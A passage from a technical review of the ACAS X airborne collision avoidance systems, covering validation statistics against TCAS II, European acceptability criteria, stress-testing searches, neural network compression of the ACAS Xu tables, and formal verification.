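All these percentages compare totals over the same set of encounters. Each pilot receives only a few RAs, and the comparison is less favourable per RA. If alerts fall by 59% while strengthenings rise by 6%, strengthenings become about two and a half times as common per alert.

The same calculation is possible for a later version, from the year ACAS Xa became a standard. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA counts for that version across 293,101 recorded US encounters.

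| | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 252,656 | 121,267 | −52% |
| Crossings | 3,196 | 1,582 | −51% |
| Reversals | 1,029 | 556 | −46% |
| Crossings per 1,000 alerts | 12.6 | 13.0 | +3% |
| Reversals per 1,000 alerts | 4.1 | 4.6 | +13% |

The last two rows are ratios of the FAA's totals. They are approximate because the FAA counted alerts by aircraft but crossings by encounter. They suggest that ACAS Xa halves the number of unpleasant advisories mainly by issuing half as many advisories overall, and that an RA is about as likely to involve a crossing or reversal as before.

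That is not necessarily a defect, because the alerts that disappear are mostly the easy, needless ones, so a larger share of the rest comes from difficult encounters. But it weakens the argument that crews will find individual ACAS Xa advisories more agreeable. The counts do support the claim that crews will be interrupted less.

The safety gain had also shrunk since 2013, when Holland and colleagues found a 59% reduction in the probability of an NMAC for general US traffic. In the FAA's figures, ACAS Xa reduced that probability by 17 to 20% in two general sets of simulated encounters and by 54% in a set resembling the Überlingen collision. The versions differ, and the test conditions may too, so the 2013 results are better treated as evidence of what tuning can do than as a description of the system airlines can buy.

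### European criteria for an acceptable system

European authorities did not want to rely on American results alone because traffic differs between the two regions. The 500 ft passes that cause half of the recorded US alerts are rare in Europe, where level-offs near another aircraft cause most of the unwanted RAs. In 2015 SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, published its own acceptability criteria for ACAS Xa.

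Ten of the criteria were "Priority 1", which SESAR called showstoppers. A failure on a Priority 2 criterion could be acceptable if the system did better on other criteria. The table shows some criteria of each priority, with the reasons given for them.

| Priority | What the criterion measures | Threshold, compared with TCAS II | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk ratio | At least 5% lower | A safer system |
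| 1 | Number of RAs | At least 5% lower | Acceptance by pilots and air traffic services |
| 1 | Very close encounters that trigger a corrective RA | At least 95% of them | Pilots would want one |
| 1 | Climb or descend RAs to an aircraft in level flight while another levels off | At most 5% more | The climbing or descending aircraft should get the RA |
| 2 | Reversals | No increase | Pilots may not respond reliably to a change of direction |
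| 2 | Sequences of three or more RAs | No increase | Confidence in the system |
| 2 | RAs less than 6 seconds after the traffic advisory (TA) | Fewer | Time for the crew to prepare |

The thresholds for improvement were modest. SESAR required 5% fewer RAs, though it hoped for 25% fewer. Nearly all the criteria compare ACAS X with TCAS II, which crews already complain about, so "acceptable" here mostly means no worse than TCAS II.

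SESAR's 2019 *ACAS Xa European acceptability framework* summarized results for successive versions of the system. Run 15.4 reduced alerts by 90% when a single aircraft levelled off 1,000 ft from another, and it was 16% safer if every airliner carried it. But SESAR listed many concerns. The system could reverse an RA three times, or reverse it into a crossing, and SESAR expected such sequences to be stressful for pilots, who might not comply. The 2013 team had ruled out second reversals with an infinite penalty, so a later version must have permitted them again. SESAR also found more strengthenings, crossings and complex sequences than with TCAS II, and concluded that the benefits of ACAS Xa depended more heavily on crews following it faithfully.

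The programme ran 17 fast-time simulations and one with people. In that one, airline and test pilots flew from Paris to London and back in a simulator and received 12 RAs from a slightly earlier version, Run 14. They found the advisories satisfactory except in one situation, where they thought the RA came too late. Twelve advisories are too few to reveal rare faults, and these came from ordinary encounters. Still, direct evidence from pilots about ACAS Xa is scarce, and this evidence is mostly favourable.

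### The 2022 validation

The FAA received SESAR's concerns, and Change Proposal 1 revised the standard. *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the revised ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1. EUROCONTROL wrote the report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had to decide whether to allow the system.

The study used recorded encounters wherever it could. Air traffic services covering nine countries supplied radar data from more than 12 million flight hours, nearly all from 2015 and 2016. EUROCONTROL extracted about 1.6 million close pairs of aircraft and kept 1,628 encounters in which at least one of the two systems issued an RA in simulation. This selection is fairer than the American one because it includes encounters in which only ACAS Xa alerts.

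Recordings contain too few dangerous encounters to measure collision risk. EUROCONTROL therefore built an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach each other, and used it to generate artificial encounters. When a recording showed that a crew had received an RA, the modellers first removed its effect from the flight path. One set had 9 million encounters in which the aircraft passed within 500 ft of each other horizontally, equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Another had 200,000 encounters with up to 5 nautical miles between the aircraft, for operational questions that the recordings were too few to settle. The safety runs alone took about three months of computing.

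| Measure | TCAS II version 7.1 | Revised ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| RAs in the recorded encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Risk ratio when pilots comply | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio when both aircraft have the system but one pilot does not comply | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Very close encounters with a corrective RA | 97% | 85% |
| Risk ratio between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, both aircraft equipped and both pilots complying | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
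| RAs with a late or missing TA, against unequipped aircraft | 71 | 104 |
| Deviations of more than 300 ft, against unequipped aircraft | 71 | 99 |
| RAs to aircraft levelling off from a climb or descent slower than 1,500 ft/min | 1 | 6 |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure applies if the other aircraft broadcasts its position and the higher if it does not.

The number of RAs fell by about 60% in the recordings and by about 44% in the artificial encounters. It fell by 86% in recorded encounters where one aircraft levelled off 1,000 ft from another. RAs in that situation are one of the most common complaints about TCAS II.

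When pilots comply, ACAS Xa's safety gain of 16 to 24% over TCAS II comes almost entirely from encounters with unequipped aircraft. If both aircraft are equipped and both crews follow their advisories, the risk ratio is below 0.2% with either system, and EUROCONTROL found no significant overall difference. The gain is largest, about 47%, when both aircraft are equipped and one crew does not respond. These results do not show whether crews are more willing to follow ACAS Xa than TCAS II.

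Several of SESAR's concerns about difficult sequences had eased. In the artificial encounters, crossings fell by 43%, strengthenings by 73% and sequences of three or more RAs by 71%. Strengthenings had risen by 6% in the 2013 results, which is another reason not to apply the older figures to the present system. Results for reversals were mixed. They fell sharply between equipped aircraft but rose against unequipped ones, by 37% in the artificial encounters and by more than 100% in the recordings, where the numbers were small. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that reversals might increase overall but considered this tolerable given the improvement in safety. It did not test multiple reversals in Überlingen-like encounters, leaving those to the American validation.

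### A showstopper that did not stop the show

The result on very close encounters is the most instructive for acceptance. SESAR defined these as encounters that would bring two aircraft within half a nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically near airports, or within 1 nautical mile and 600 ft en route. The recordings contained 86 of them. A system had to give a corrective RA in at least 95%, so it could miss no more than 4. TCAS II missed 2, and ACAS Xa missed 13.

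This was a Priority 1 criterion, and the revised ACAS Xa clearly failed it. EUROCONTROL reports that the aircraft converged very slowly in all the missed encounters, and that the missing alerts had no substantial effect on collision risk. The joint American and European working groups on the standard discussed the failure and accepted it in exchange for fewer alerts and lower overall risk.

That reasoning is sound as far as safety goes, but the criterion was included because pilots would want an advisory when another aircraft comes so close. A crew that sees an aircraft 500 ft away and hears no command may conclude that the system has failed, even if the logic correctly calculated that the aircraft would miss. Evidence about collision risk cannot show whether crews will accept that silence. The working groups included people with operational experience, which gives their judgment some weight,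 but no one simulated or surveyed the reactions of ordinary crews for this study.

Late traffic advisories (TAs) could also affect trust. EUROCONTROL treats fewer than about 6 seconds between a TA and a resolution advisory (RA) as inadequate. In the recordings, ACAS Xa had more such cases than TCAS II against unequipped aircraft (104 versus 71) but fewer between equipped aircraft (66 versus 187). ACAS Xa produced fewer late TAs overall, but the number of RAs fell proportionally more, so the share of RAs with too little warning rose from about 16% with TCAS II to 27% with ACAS Xa. In the artificial encounters, the total number of late TAs rose by 69%.

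Deviations of more than 300 ft matter mainly to controllers. SESAR had already linked larger deviations to the lack of weakening RAs. The recordings show a 39% increase in these deviations in encounters with unequipped aircraft, while the artificial encounters show a 31% decrease. EUROCONTROL trusts the recordings more, since a model can distort the traffic it imitates. This disagreement is a reason for caution about every metric for which only the model had enough cases.

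ICAO recommends a vertical rate below 1,500 ft/min in the last 1,000 ft of a climb or descent when other traffic is near, to avoid needless RAs. In 12 million flight hours, ACAS Xa issued six RAs to aircraft that were flying this way, and TCAS II issued one. Six is very few, but the crews receiving them would have some reason to feel badly treated, since they had followed the recommendation.

One altitude band also became less safe. Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, when both aircraft were equipped and both crews complied, the risk ratio rose from 0.36% to as much as 0.46%. EUROCONTROL traced the increase to vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or both descend. In some of these, ACAS Xa issued one aircraft an advisory to level off on the far side of the other's altitude, and complying brought the two closer together. The resulting NMACs are called induced, meaning they would not have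 happened without the system. They harm acceptance more than failures to prevent a collision do, because the crew gets into danger by obeying.

EUROCONTROL defends this result on the grounds that real crews do not always follow their RAs. The loss is about 0.1 percentage points when both crews follow them, and the gain is 1.8 points when one does not. The gain therefore outweighs the loss if more than about 1 crew in 18 fails to follow its RA, and operational studies suggest that the real proportion is higher. The argument holds for today's crews but would weaken if compliance became nearly perfect, though the remaining risk would then be very small with either system.

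The report is inconsistent on one Priority 1 criterion, which concerns climb and descend RAs given to level aircraft. Its discussion describes an increase in these RAs in the artificial encounters, but its summary of results lists a decrease of about a third. By EUROCONTROL's count, the revised ACAS Xa at least partly met seven of the ten Priority 1 criteria, at least partly failed two, and showed no significant difference on one. EUROCONTROL nonetheless recommended that Europe accept the system and monitor it closely in service. It treated the criteria as guidance because SESAR had written them to steer development and nobody had tried many of the thresholds before.

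### Searching for encounters that go wrong

Simulating typical traffic finds rare faults slowly. It revealed the ten reversals in 21 seconds because the first version reversed so often. A sequence that occurs once in a billion encounters might never appear in a random sample, so several researchers have built programs that deliberately search for faults.

Zou, Alexander and McDermid, computer scientists at the University of York, argued that logic generated from a model and a set of preferences raises new problems for safety assurance, particularly validation. They proposed using a genetic algorithm to search for encounters that the system handles badly. The algorithm simulates a varied collection of encounters and scores how badly each one goes. It keeps the worst, combines and alters them to produce new encounters, and repeats the process, so the encounters become harder for the system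 with each generation. A York thesis, *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense and Avoid Algorithms with Agent Based Simulation*, applied this type of search to a prototype of ACAS Xu.

Lee and colleagues worked with the ACAS Xa validation team and used a different method, adaptive stress testing. It looks for the most likely way in which an encounter can end in an NMAC. The distinction matters because almost any system fails if the other pilot behaves wildly enough, and such failures say little about service. The program controls the random choices in the simulation, such as when an aircraft turns or changes its vertical rate, and gives each complete encounter a score:

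score = Σ log p + (R if an NMAC occurs, otherwise −d)

Here p is the probability density of each step under a model of normal flying, R is a bonus for reaching an NMAC, and d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Improbable steps lower the score, and closer misses score better than wider ones, so the score can guide the search even before the program finds a failure. The program explores the possible continuations as a tree and concentrates on the branches that have scored well.

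In 100 two-aircraft encounters, this search found 18 that could end in an NMAC with a prototype of ACAS Xa. In a separate comparison, random simulation with the same computing time found none. Most of the failures combined several unlikely events, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude during the 5 seconds before a pilot responds. In others, the pilot manoeuvred against the RA before complying. ACAS Xa resolved most encounters in which pilots did this, and failed mainly when the wrong manoeuvre was very aggressive.

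The team also ran ACAS Xa and TCAS II side by side and rewarded encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations they kept 27,000 simulated encounters. Of these, 28 ended in an NMAC with ACAS Xa but not with TCAS II. With the roles exchanged, 39 ended in an NMAC with TCAS II only. Some of the ACAS Xa failures occurred because it alerts later, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Some of the TCAS II failures involved crossing RAs that the system then reversed, a sequence that developers expect pilots to dislike.

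None of these searches was designed to find advisories that pilots would reject. Lee and colleagues defined failure as an NMAC, so an encounter with five changes of command and a safe outcome would count as a success. The same method could find the most likely encounters that produce a double reversal, or a climb towards an aircraft that the crew can see, if that event replaced the NMAC in the score. Pilots could then judge those encounters in a simulator. This would test acceptability much more directly than counting reversals, and it would focus scarce simulator time on the advisories most likely to cause trouble.

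### From the metrics to acceptance

The metrics are partly based on what pilots have told developers. Holland and colleagues report that pilots singled out reversals and crossings as undesirable during the original development of TCAS. But engineers chose which of the pilots' dislikes to measure, and SESAR's experts set the European thresholds. SESAR noted that it still had to consult a wider operational community about one threshold, which covers climb and descend advisories issued to level aircraft.

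The only complaint from the pilots on the simulated Paris–London flights was that an RA came too late. EUROCONTROL's criteria include limits on the time between a TA and an RA, between one RA and the next, and between "Clear of conflict" and the CPA, but none limits how late the first RA may come. A version of ACAS Xa could therefore meet all the criteria and still draw the same complaint from pilots.

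Testing the system on the same quantities used to tune it can also mislead. The optimization penalizes reversals, crossings and changes in vertical rate, and the engineers adjusted those penalties until the corresponding metrics came out well. Good scores show that the tuning worked, but they are weak evidence about anything the optimization doesn't penalize, such as whether an advisory makes sense given what the controller has just said.

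Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, makes a related objection in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. Designers tune the logic against particular models of traffic and pilots, so the design may inherit those models' biases, and certifying authorities need sufficiently independent methods to detect this. Stroeve also notes that the published standards omit the cost function. An outside pilots' association can obtain the finished tables but cannot learn from the standard how heavily the final version weighs a reversal against an extra alert.

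The pilot model is a more basic difficulty, because in EUROCONTROL's main simulations every pilot follows every RA with exactly the standard delay and acceleration, however odd the RA may seem. EUROCONTROL mentions models in which pilots react differently to different RAs, but did not use them. It therefore calculated acceptability for pilots who accept every RA. The study's alternative is a pilot who ignores every RA, good or bad.

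This affects the metrics as well as their interpretation. If a crew hesitates over a surprising RA, the aircraft will be in a different place a few seconds later, and the system may strengthen or reverse the advisory. One doubtful advisory can thus lead to several, which a simulation with pilots who always comply will not count. Stroeve simulated encounters repeatedly with random sensor errors and varied pilot responses, and found that pilot performance affected the outcome far more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Compared with these simulations, conventional estimates of NMAC probability were often too low. In an appendix, EUROCONTROL similarly describes better collision-avoidance logic as a secondary improvement as long as pilots do not follow their RAs accurately.

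Even a perfect model of a pilot's control inputs would not capture the pilot's opinion of the system. Developers hope that crews will trust alerts more if fewer of them are needless. EUROCONTROL gives this as a reason for measuring alert rates, since pilots may learn to ignore RAs if false alerts are frequent. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a simulation can confirm only that there are fewer alerts, not that crews trust the remaining ones more.

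Individual crews may barely notice the change. At the rates in the European recordings, an aircraft would have an RA about every 7,400 flight hours with TCAS II and every 18,800 with ACAS Xa. For a pilot who flies 800 hours a year, that is one RA in 9 years compared with one in more than 20. SESAR adds that the changeover may be too slow for pilots or controllers to notice the benefit. A pilot's opinion of ACAS Xa may therefore depend more on whether a single advisory seemed right than on the 60% reduction in alerts.

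## Neural networks proposed to replace the ACAS Xu tables

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large uncrewed aircraft, advises turns as well as climbs and descents. The table of turn advisories needs more memory than certified aircraft computers usually have, so researchers at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed replacing it with neural networks about a thousandth of its size. Because the networks only approximate the table, a remote pilot would sometimes get a different advisory from the one the optimization chose.

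The published system does not use these networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes tables as the certified decision logic. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, some of whom work at Lincoln Laboratory, also describes the ACAS X logic as a numeric table and mentions neural networks only as a subject of recent research. The networks are mainly a benchmark for research on proving properties of neural networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) calls the system one of the most popular benchmarks in that field. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), on verifying another type of network, still cites ACAS Xu as a sign that such proofs can work on real systems.

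### A table with seven dimensions

Each entry in the horizontal table depends on seven quantities, two more than in the vertical table. The resulting grid has 120 million states, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen's *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

For each state, the table holds a score for each of five actions. One is "clear of conflict", which means no alert. The others are weak turns at 1.5° per second and strong turns at 3° per second, each to the left or right. The table contains 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 GB. The original calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes, which engineers had already reduced by thinning out the grid by a factor of 180 where the scores change smoothly.

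Modern computers can hold 2 GB, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted the logic to run on existing equipment. They know of no formal limit, but estimate that anything under 120 MB would fit. Earlier methods that removed repetition and symmetry from the table did not shrink it enough. The team tried decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes-or-no questions, but in more than 6% of states, trees of up to 100 MB chose a different action than the table did.

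### Training a network to keep the best action

The proposed network takes the seven quantities as inputs and produces five scores, one for each action. Six layers of units connect the inputs to the scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the network's scores resemble those in the table. The aircraft then needs to store only the weights, about 600,000 numbers that take up 2.4 MB.

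Such a network is usually trained by minimizing the average squared error of its scores, but a network with accurate scores can still give bad advice. Suppose the table gives a weak left turn a score of 3.0 and a weak right turn a score of 3.2, where lower is better. One network estimates these scores as 3.15 and 3.05, and another estimates them as 2.85 and 3.35. Every estimate is off by 0.15, so the squared errors are equal, but the first network selects the right turn and the second selects the left.

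Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss function, a measure of error that adds an extra penalty when the network rates the best action too low or any other action too high. In the example, this penalty would apply to the first network but not the second. With ordinary squared error, the network's advisory matched the table's in 72–74% of the states where the table calls for a turn. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%. Over all states, including the many where no alert is needed, the network's action differed from the table's 2.02% of the time.

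This network was small enough but about 50 times slower than looking up the table, a serious problem because the system has to handle up to 30 other aircraft and finish its calculations every second. The team therefore divided the work among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Only one runs for any given state. Together they use about as much memory as the single large network, and they run slightly faster than the table.

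The first set of 45 networks performed worse than the table in some respects. Julian and colleagues improved the training and compared the results over 10 million simulated encounters.

| Share of encounters with | Table | First 45 networks | Final 45 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near mid-air collision (NMAC) | 0.0147% | 0.0185% | 0.0145% |
| An alert | 67.1% | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| A reversal | 2.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
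| An alert interrupted by "clear of conflict" | 9.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

One cause of the early trouble was a penalty in the table that stops an alert from ending while the aircraft are still on course to pass close to each other. The penalty creates an abrupt step in the scores, and networks reproduce steps poorly. The team took the penalty out of the training data and added it back to the network's output.

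The other cause was the asymmetric loss, which had the side effect of widening the gap between the best action and the second best. The online costs, which for example stop a strong turn from ending too early, therefore had too little effect on the network's choice. Julian and colleagues solved most of the problem by including the online costs in the training. This matters for acceptance because engineers use online costs to suppress behaviour that users dislike. They can adjust such a cost without changing a table, but they might have to retrain a network.

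The final networks match the table on safety and alert slightly less often, but they reverse their advisories in 16% more encounters. Julian and colleagues call this a slight increase. Because the networks also alert less often, an encounter with an alert is about 20% more likely to involve a reversal under the networks than under the table.

### What a disagreement means for a pilot

Disagreements between a network and a table usually occur in states where two actions have almost the same score. These states lie along the boundaries between regions where different advisories are best, and the network's boundaries are in slightly different places from the table's.

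When the network moves a boundary between advisories, the pilot often gets the same advisory at a different time. If two aircraft are closing at 500 ft per second and the network moves the boundary of the alerting region outward by 1,000 ft, the alert comes 2 seconds earlier. But if the boundary is between a left turn and a right turn, the pilot may be told to turn the other way.

Julian and colleagues show two encounters in which the network prevents a near mid-air collision that occurs with the table. In one, the network alerts 7 seconds earlier than the table, and in the other it advises the opposite turn. They attribute these results to the table's coarse grid. The horizontal table uses the entry for the nearest grid point, whereas the network's output varies smoothly between points and sometimes gives better values there. The network is therefore not always wrong when it disagrees with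 the table, though two selected encounters cannot show how often it is right.

The 2.02% figure is a poor guide to what pilots would experience. It counts every state in the grid equally, although aircraft seldom enter most of them, and a single encounter passes through dozens of states. One disagreement can also change later advisories, because the choice among the 45 networks depends on the previous advisory.

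The overall figure also doesn't show how much agreement drops in dangerous states. Boniol and colleagues compared their tables with five of the 45 networks. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the tables give no alert, but in only 57–70% of states where they call for a turn. Julian and colleagues found 90–94% agreement in turn states for their large network. Part of the gap may come from a difference between the tables. Boniol and colleagues' tables have about 90 million states for each previous advisory, or some 450 million in all, while the table that Julian and colleagues describe has 120 million, so the networks may have been faithfully imitating an older table.

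Networks also make it harder to explain an advisory after an incident. An investigator can read five scores from a network, just as from a table, and see which action scored best. But the large network's scores typically differed from the table's by about 0.9, where the table's scores have a standard deviation of about 18. If the top two scores differ by less than this typical error, the advisory may result from an approximation error in training rather than a preference the engineers built into the costs.

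None of this work tested how pilots react. Julian and colleagues used simulated encounters, Boniol and colleagues compared stored advisories, and Bak and Tran assumed that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. These studies therefore cannot show whether a remote pilot would notice or mind the difference between a network and a table.

### Proving what a network will do

Simulation covers millions of situations, but a network accepts any combination of input values and could behave strangely between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for checking a network's behavior for every input in a chosen region. Its lead author, Guy Katz, is not the Katz of the 2025 review.

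Each unit either passes on its sum, in which case it behaves like a linear equation, or passes on zero and can be ignored. Fixing which units are on and which are off therefore turns the network into a set of linear equations, which computers can solve efficiently. But each of the 45 networks has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, too many to try one by one. Reluplex starts without fixing the pattern. It lets some units temporarily violate the on-off rule, repairs them one by one, and tries both settings of a unit only when repeated repairs fail. Settling about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

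To check a property, an engineer describes a region of inputs and an output that should never occur there. Reluplex then searches for an input that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one, the engineer has a concrete counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region. The team checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
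|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never gives "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Holds |
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer within the time limit |
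| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network either repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails |

The team decided that the 35 failures were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the other aircraft is far away.

The last failure was a real fault. It occurs when another aircraft is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds to go before vertical separation is lost, and the remote pilot is already making a weak left turn. For at least one input in this region, the network advises either a strong left turn or a turn to the right, instead of continuing the weak left turn or ending it. A pilot could reasonably find either advisory odd with so much time left. The table gives a different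 advisory for that input, and simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy. The team planned to correct it by retraining the network. Boniol and colleagues later found that the same property holds for their tables, which also suggests that the compression caused the fault.

Even a property that holds may guarantee very little. The first property in the table covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, with each aircraft flying at more than 950 ft per second. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, too late for any turn to help. The proof shows that the network alerts at that point, but not that it alerts in time or that its turns prevent collisions.

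### Following the advisories to the end

To find out whether the networks prevent collisions, an analyst has to consider how the aircraft moves after each advisory and what the network advises next. Bak and Tran worked backwards from every possible NMAC, calculating which positions could have led to it one second earlier, and repeated the calculation for each second before that. If a chain reached back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the system had failed to prevent a collision even though it could have detected the other aircraft from the start of the encounter.

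To make the number of cases manageable, the researchers rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. When the rounded system failed, they replayed the encounter with the original networks. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each advisory immediately, and that the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed.

The search found real failures within about a minute. In one, a fast aircraft approaches from behind and the uncrewed aircraft is already moving out of its path when the network commands a turn back into it. This is an induced collision, like those EUROCONTROL found for ACAS Xa in vertical chases, and a pilot would have to disobey the system to stay safe. In another failure, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The jump happens as the other aircraft passes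 directly behind and its bearing changes from −180° to +180°. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause, because the two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Most of the reported failures involved a slow uncrewed aircraft and a fast intruder. Restricting the uncrewed aircraft's speed to 1,000–1,200 ft per second made it possible to prove the rounded system safe, but at 964 ft per second the original networks failed again. Random simulation under the same ideal conditions found about 17 failures in every 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, and on average fewer than one in 10 million when the aircraft were also converging vertically. A simulation campaign of the usual size could easily miss such cases.

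The paper's title attributes the failures to the compression, but Bak and Tran did not test the table in the same encounters, so some of the failures might have nothing to do with the networks. In one, the uncrewed aircraft begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but it flies too slowly to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this, and a table with the same range could have the same weakness.

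### Checking the vertical tables

Tables can also contain unexpected advisories, as a separate project showed for ACAS Xa. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team on run 13, a version earlier than those in the European studies. They used a hybrid-systems model, which combines step-by-step decisions, such as issuing a new advisory, with the continuous motion of the aircraft.

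For each advisory, the team worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have an NMAC. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Then they checked the table's choice at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points against the regions. A point counted as a counterexample if it was outside the safe region for the table's advisory but inside the safe region for another available advisory. For a pilot who responds after 3 seconds, 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples.

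One of these counterexamples shows how following a mild advisory could cause a collision. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards another that is 1,200 ft higher, 4,000 ft ahead and descending at the same rate. If both continue, they reach the same altitude before they meet horizontally, and pass with about 1,000 ft of vertical separation. But the table issues "Do not climb". The pilot levels off at once, and 22 seconds later the other aircraft has descended to within 67 ft of its altitude. The team traced the problem mainly to an inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate.

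The 2.3% does not mean that 2.3% of advisories are dangerous, because the grid gives rare situations as much weight as common ones and the proof assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS Xa can change it every second. In a follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked whether a later advisory could still make the encounter safe. Accounting for later advisories reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and strongly they assumed the pilot would respond. Checking all the combinations took a cluster of computers about eight days.

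Many of the original counterexamples arise because the designers deliberately preferred mild first advisories. A system that had to be provably safe after its first advisory would need to give firm commands earlier and would interrupt crews more often. Jeannin and colleagues discussed several compromises with the developers, including adding an online cost that discourages any advisory outside its safe region.

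These proofs also assume perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies straight, and the comparison ignores online costs and the states between grid points. Cleaveland and colleagues later removed the assumption of straight flight by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre independently and even unhelpfully.

### Compressing the table without changing it

If size is the only problem with the ACAS Xu table, an exact compression method would avoid the disagreements altogether. Boniol and colleagues published one in April 2026 that uses binary decision diagrams, which resemble flow charts of yes-or-no questions. Each question is about one binary digit of the state, and the answers lead to an advisory. The diagram stores identical parts only once. This compresses the table well because large areas of it have the same best advisory.

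The order of the questions strongly affects the size of the diagram. For one of the five tables, reordering reduced the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638. The finished diagrams give the same advisories as the tables for every state in the grid.

| Version | Memory for each previous advisory | Average time on a desktop computer | Longest time on a desktop computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs |
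| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.5 µs | 2,640 µs |

The five diagrams together take up about 12 MB, well below Julian and colleagues' target of 120 MB. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average and the networks took 72 to 514. The original tables did not fit on these computers. The networks are still smaller than the diagrams, but other researchers have proposed keeping parts of the table as a "safety net" for states where a network is unreliable. According to Boniol and colleagues, that combination needs at least 65 MB of memory for each previous advisory.

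The diagrams also make properties easy to check. A computer combines the diagram for the logic with one that describes a violation of the property. If the result is empty, the property holds for the whole table. Boniol and colleagues report that several properties proved for the networks fail on the tables, but most of these conflicts are weaker than they appear. For example, the property about a strong right turn fails only on tables for previous advisories that Katz, Barrett and colleagues had not tested. Two other properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the two teams cannot have checked exactly the same statements.

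The missing scores are also the method's main drawback. A diagram saves memory partly by storing only the best advisory for each state. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that without scores their diagrams cannot handle several aircraft at once. The full system also needs the scores to deal with uncertain measurements and online costs. The diagrams reproduce the table's best advisory exactly, but they do not yet reproduce every advisory that a remote pilot would receive from the complete system. Adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

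## Experiments with pilots flying ACAS Xu and ACAS Xr

A search for published experiments in which airline crews fly ACAS Xa found only the simulated flights between Paris and London that SESAR summarized, which included 12 resolution advisories (RAs). Other trials may exist in less accessible documents. But *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, by Rorie and Smith, cites six earlier studies of ACAS X in simulators or in flight, all on ACAS Xu or ACAS Xr.

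Most of the evidence about how pilots respond to optimized advisories comes from helicopter pilots and people who fly uncrewed aircraft from the ground. In the main experiments, run by NASA, pilots usually obeyed the first command, often ignored the changes that followed it, and sometimes refused commands that would have taken the aircraft close to the ground.

### Two layers of alerts

Unlike ACAS Xa, ACAS Xu and Xr include a detect-and-avoid (DAA) function, because a remote pilot cannot look out of the window for other aircraft. DAA alerts come about 90 seconds before the closest point of approach (CPA), compared with about 30 seconds for RAs, and are meant to keep the aircraft "well clear" of others. En route, an aircraft loses well clear when three conditions hold at once: the vertical separation is 450 ft or less, the predicted horizontal miss distance is 4,000 ft or less, and a modified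 form of tau is 35 seconds or less.

When a loss of well clear is predicted, the pilot hears "Traffic, avoid" and sees yellow bands over the headings and vertical rates to avoid. The pilot chooses the manoeuvre, normally after asking the controller. With an RA, the pilot manoeuvres first and tells the controller afterwards, as in an airliner.

The RAs also include types that airline crews never see. A horizontal RA, such as "Turn right, turn right", gives the pilot a target heading. A blended RA combines a turn with a climb or descent, either from the start or with the second command added a few seconds after the first.

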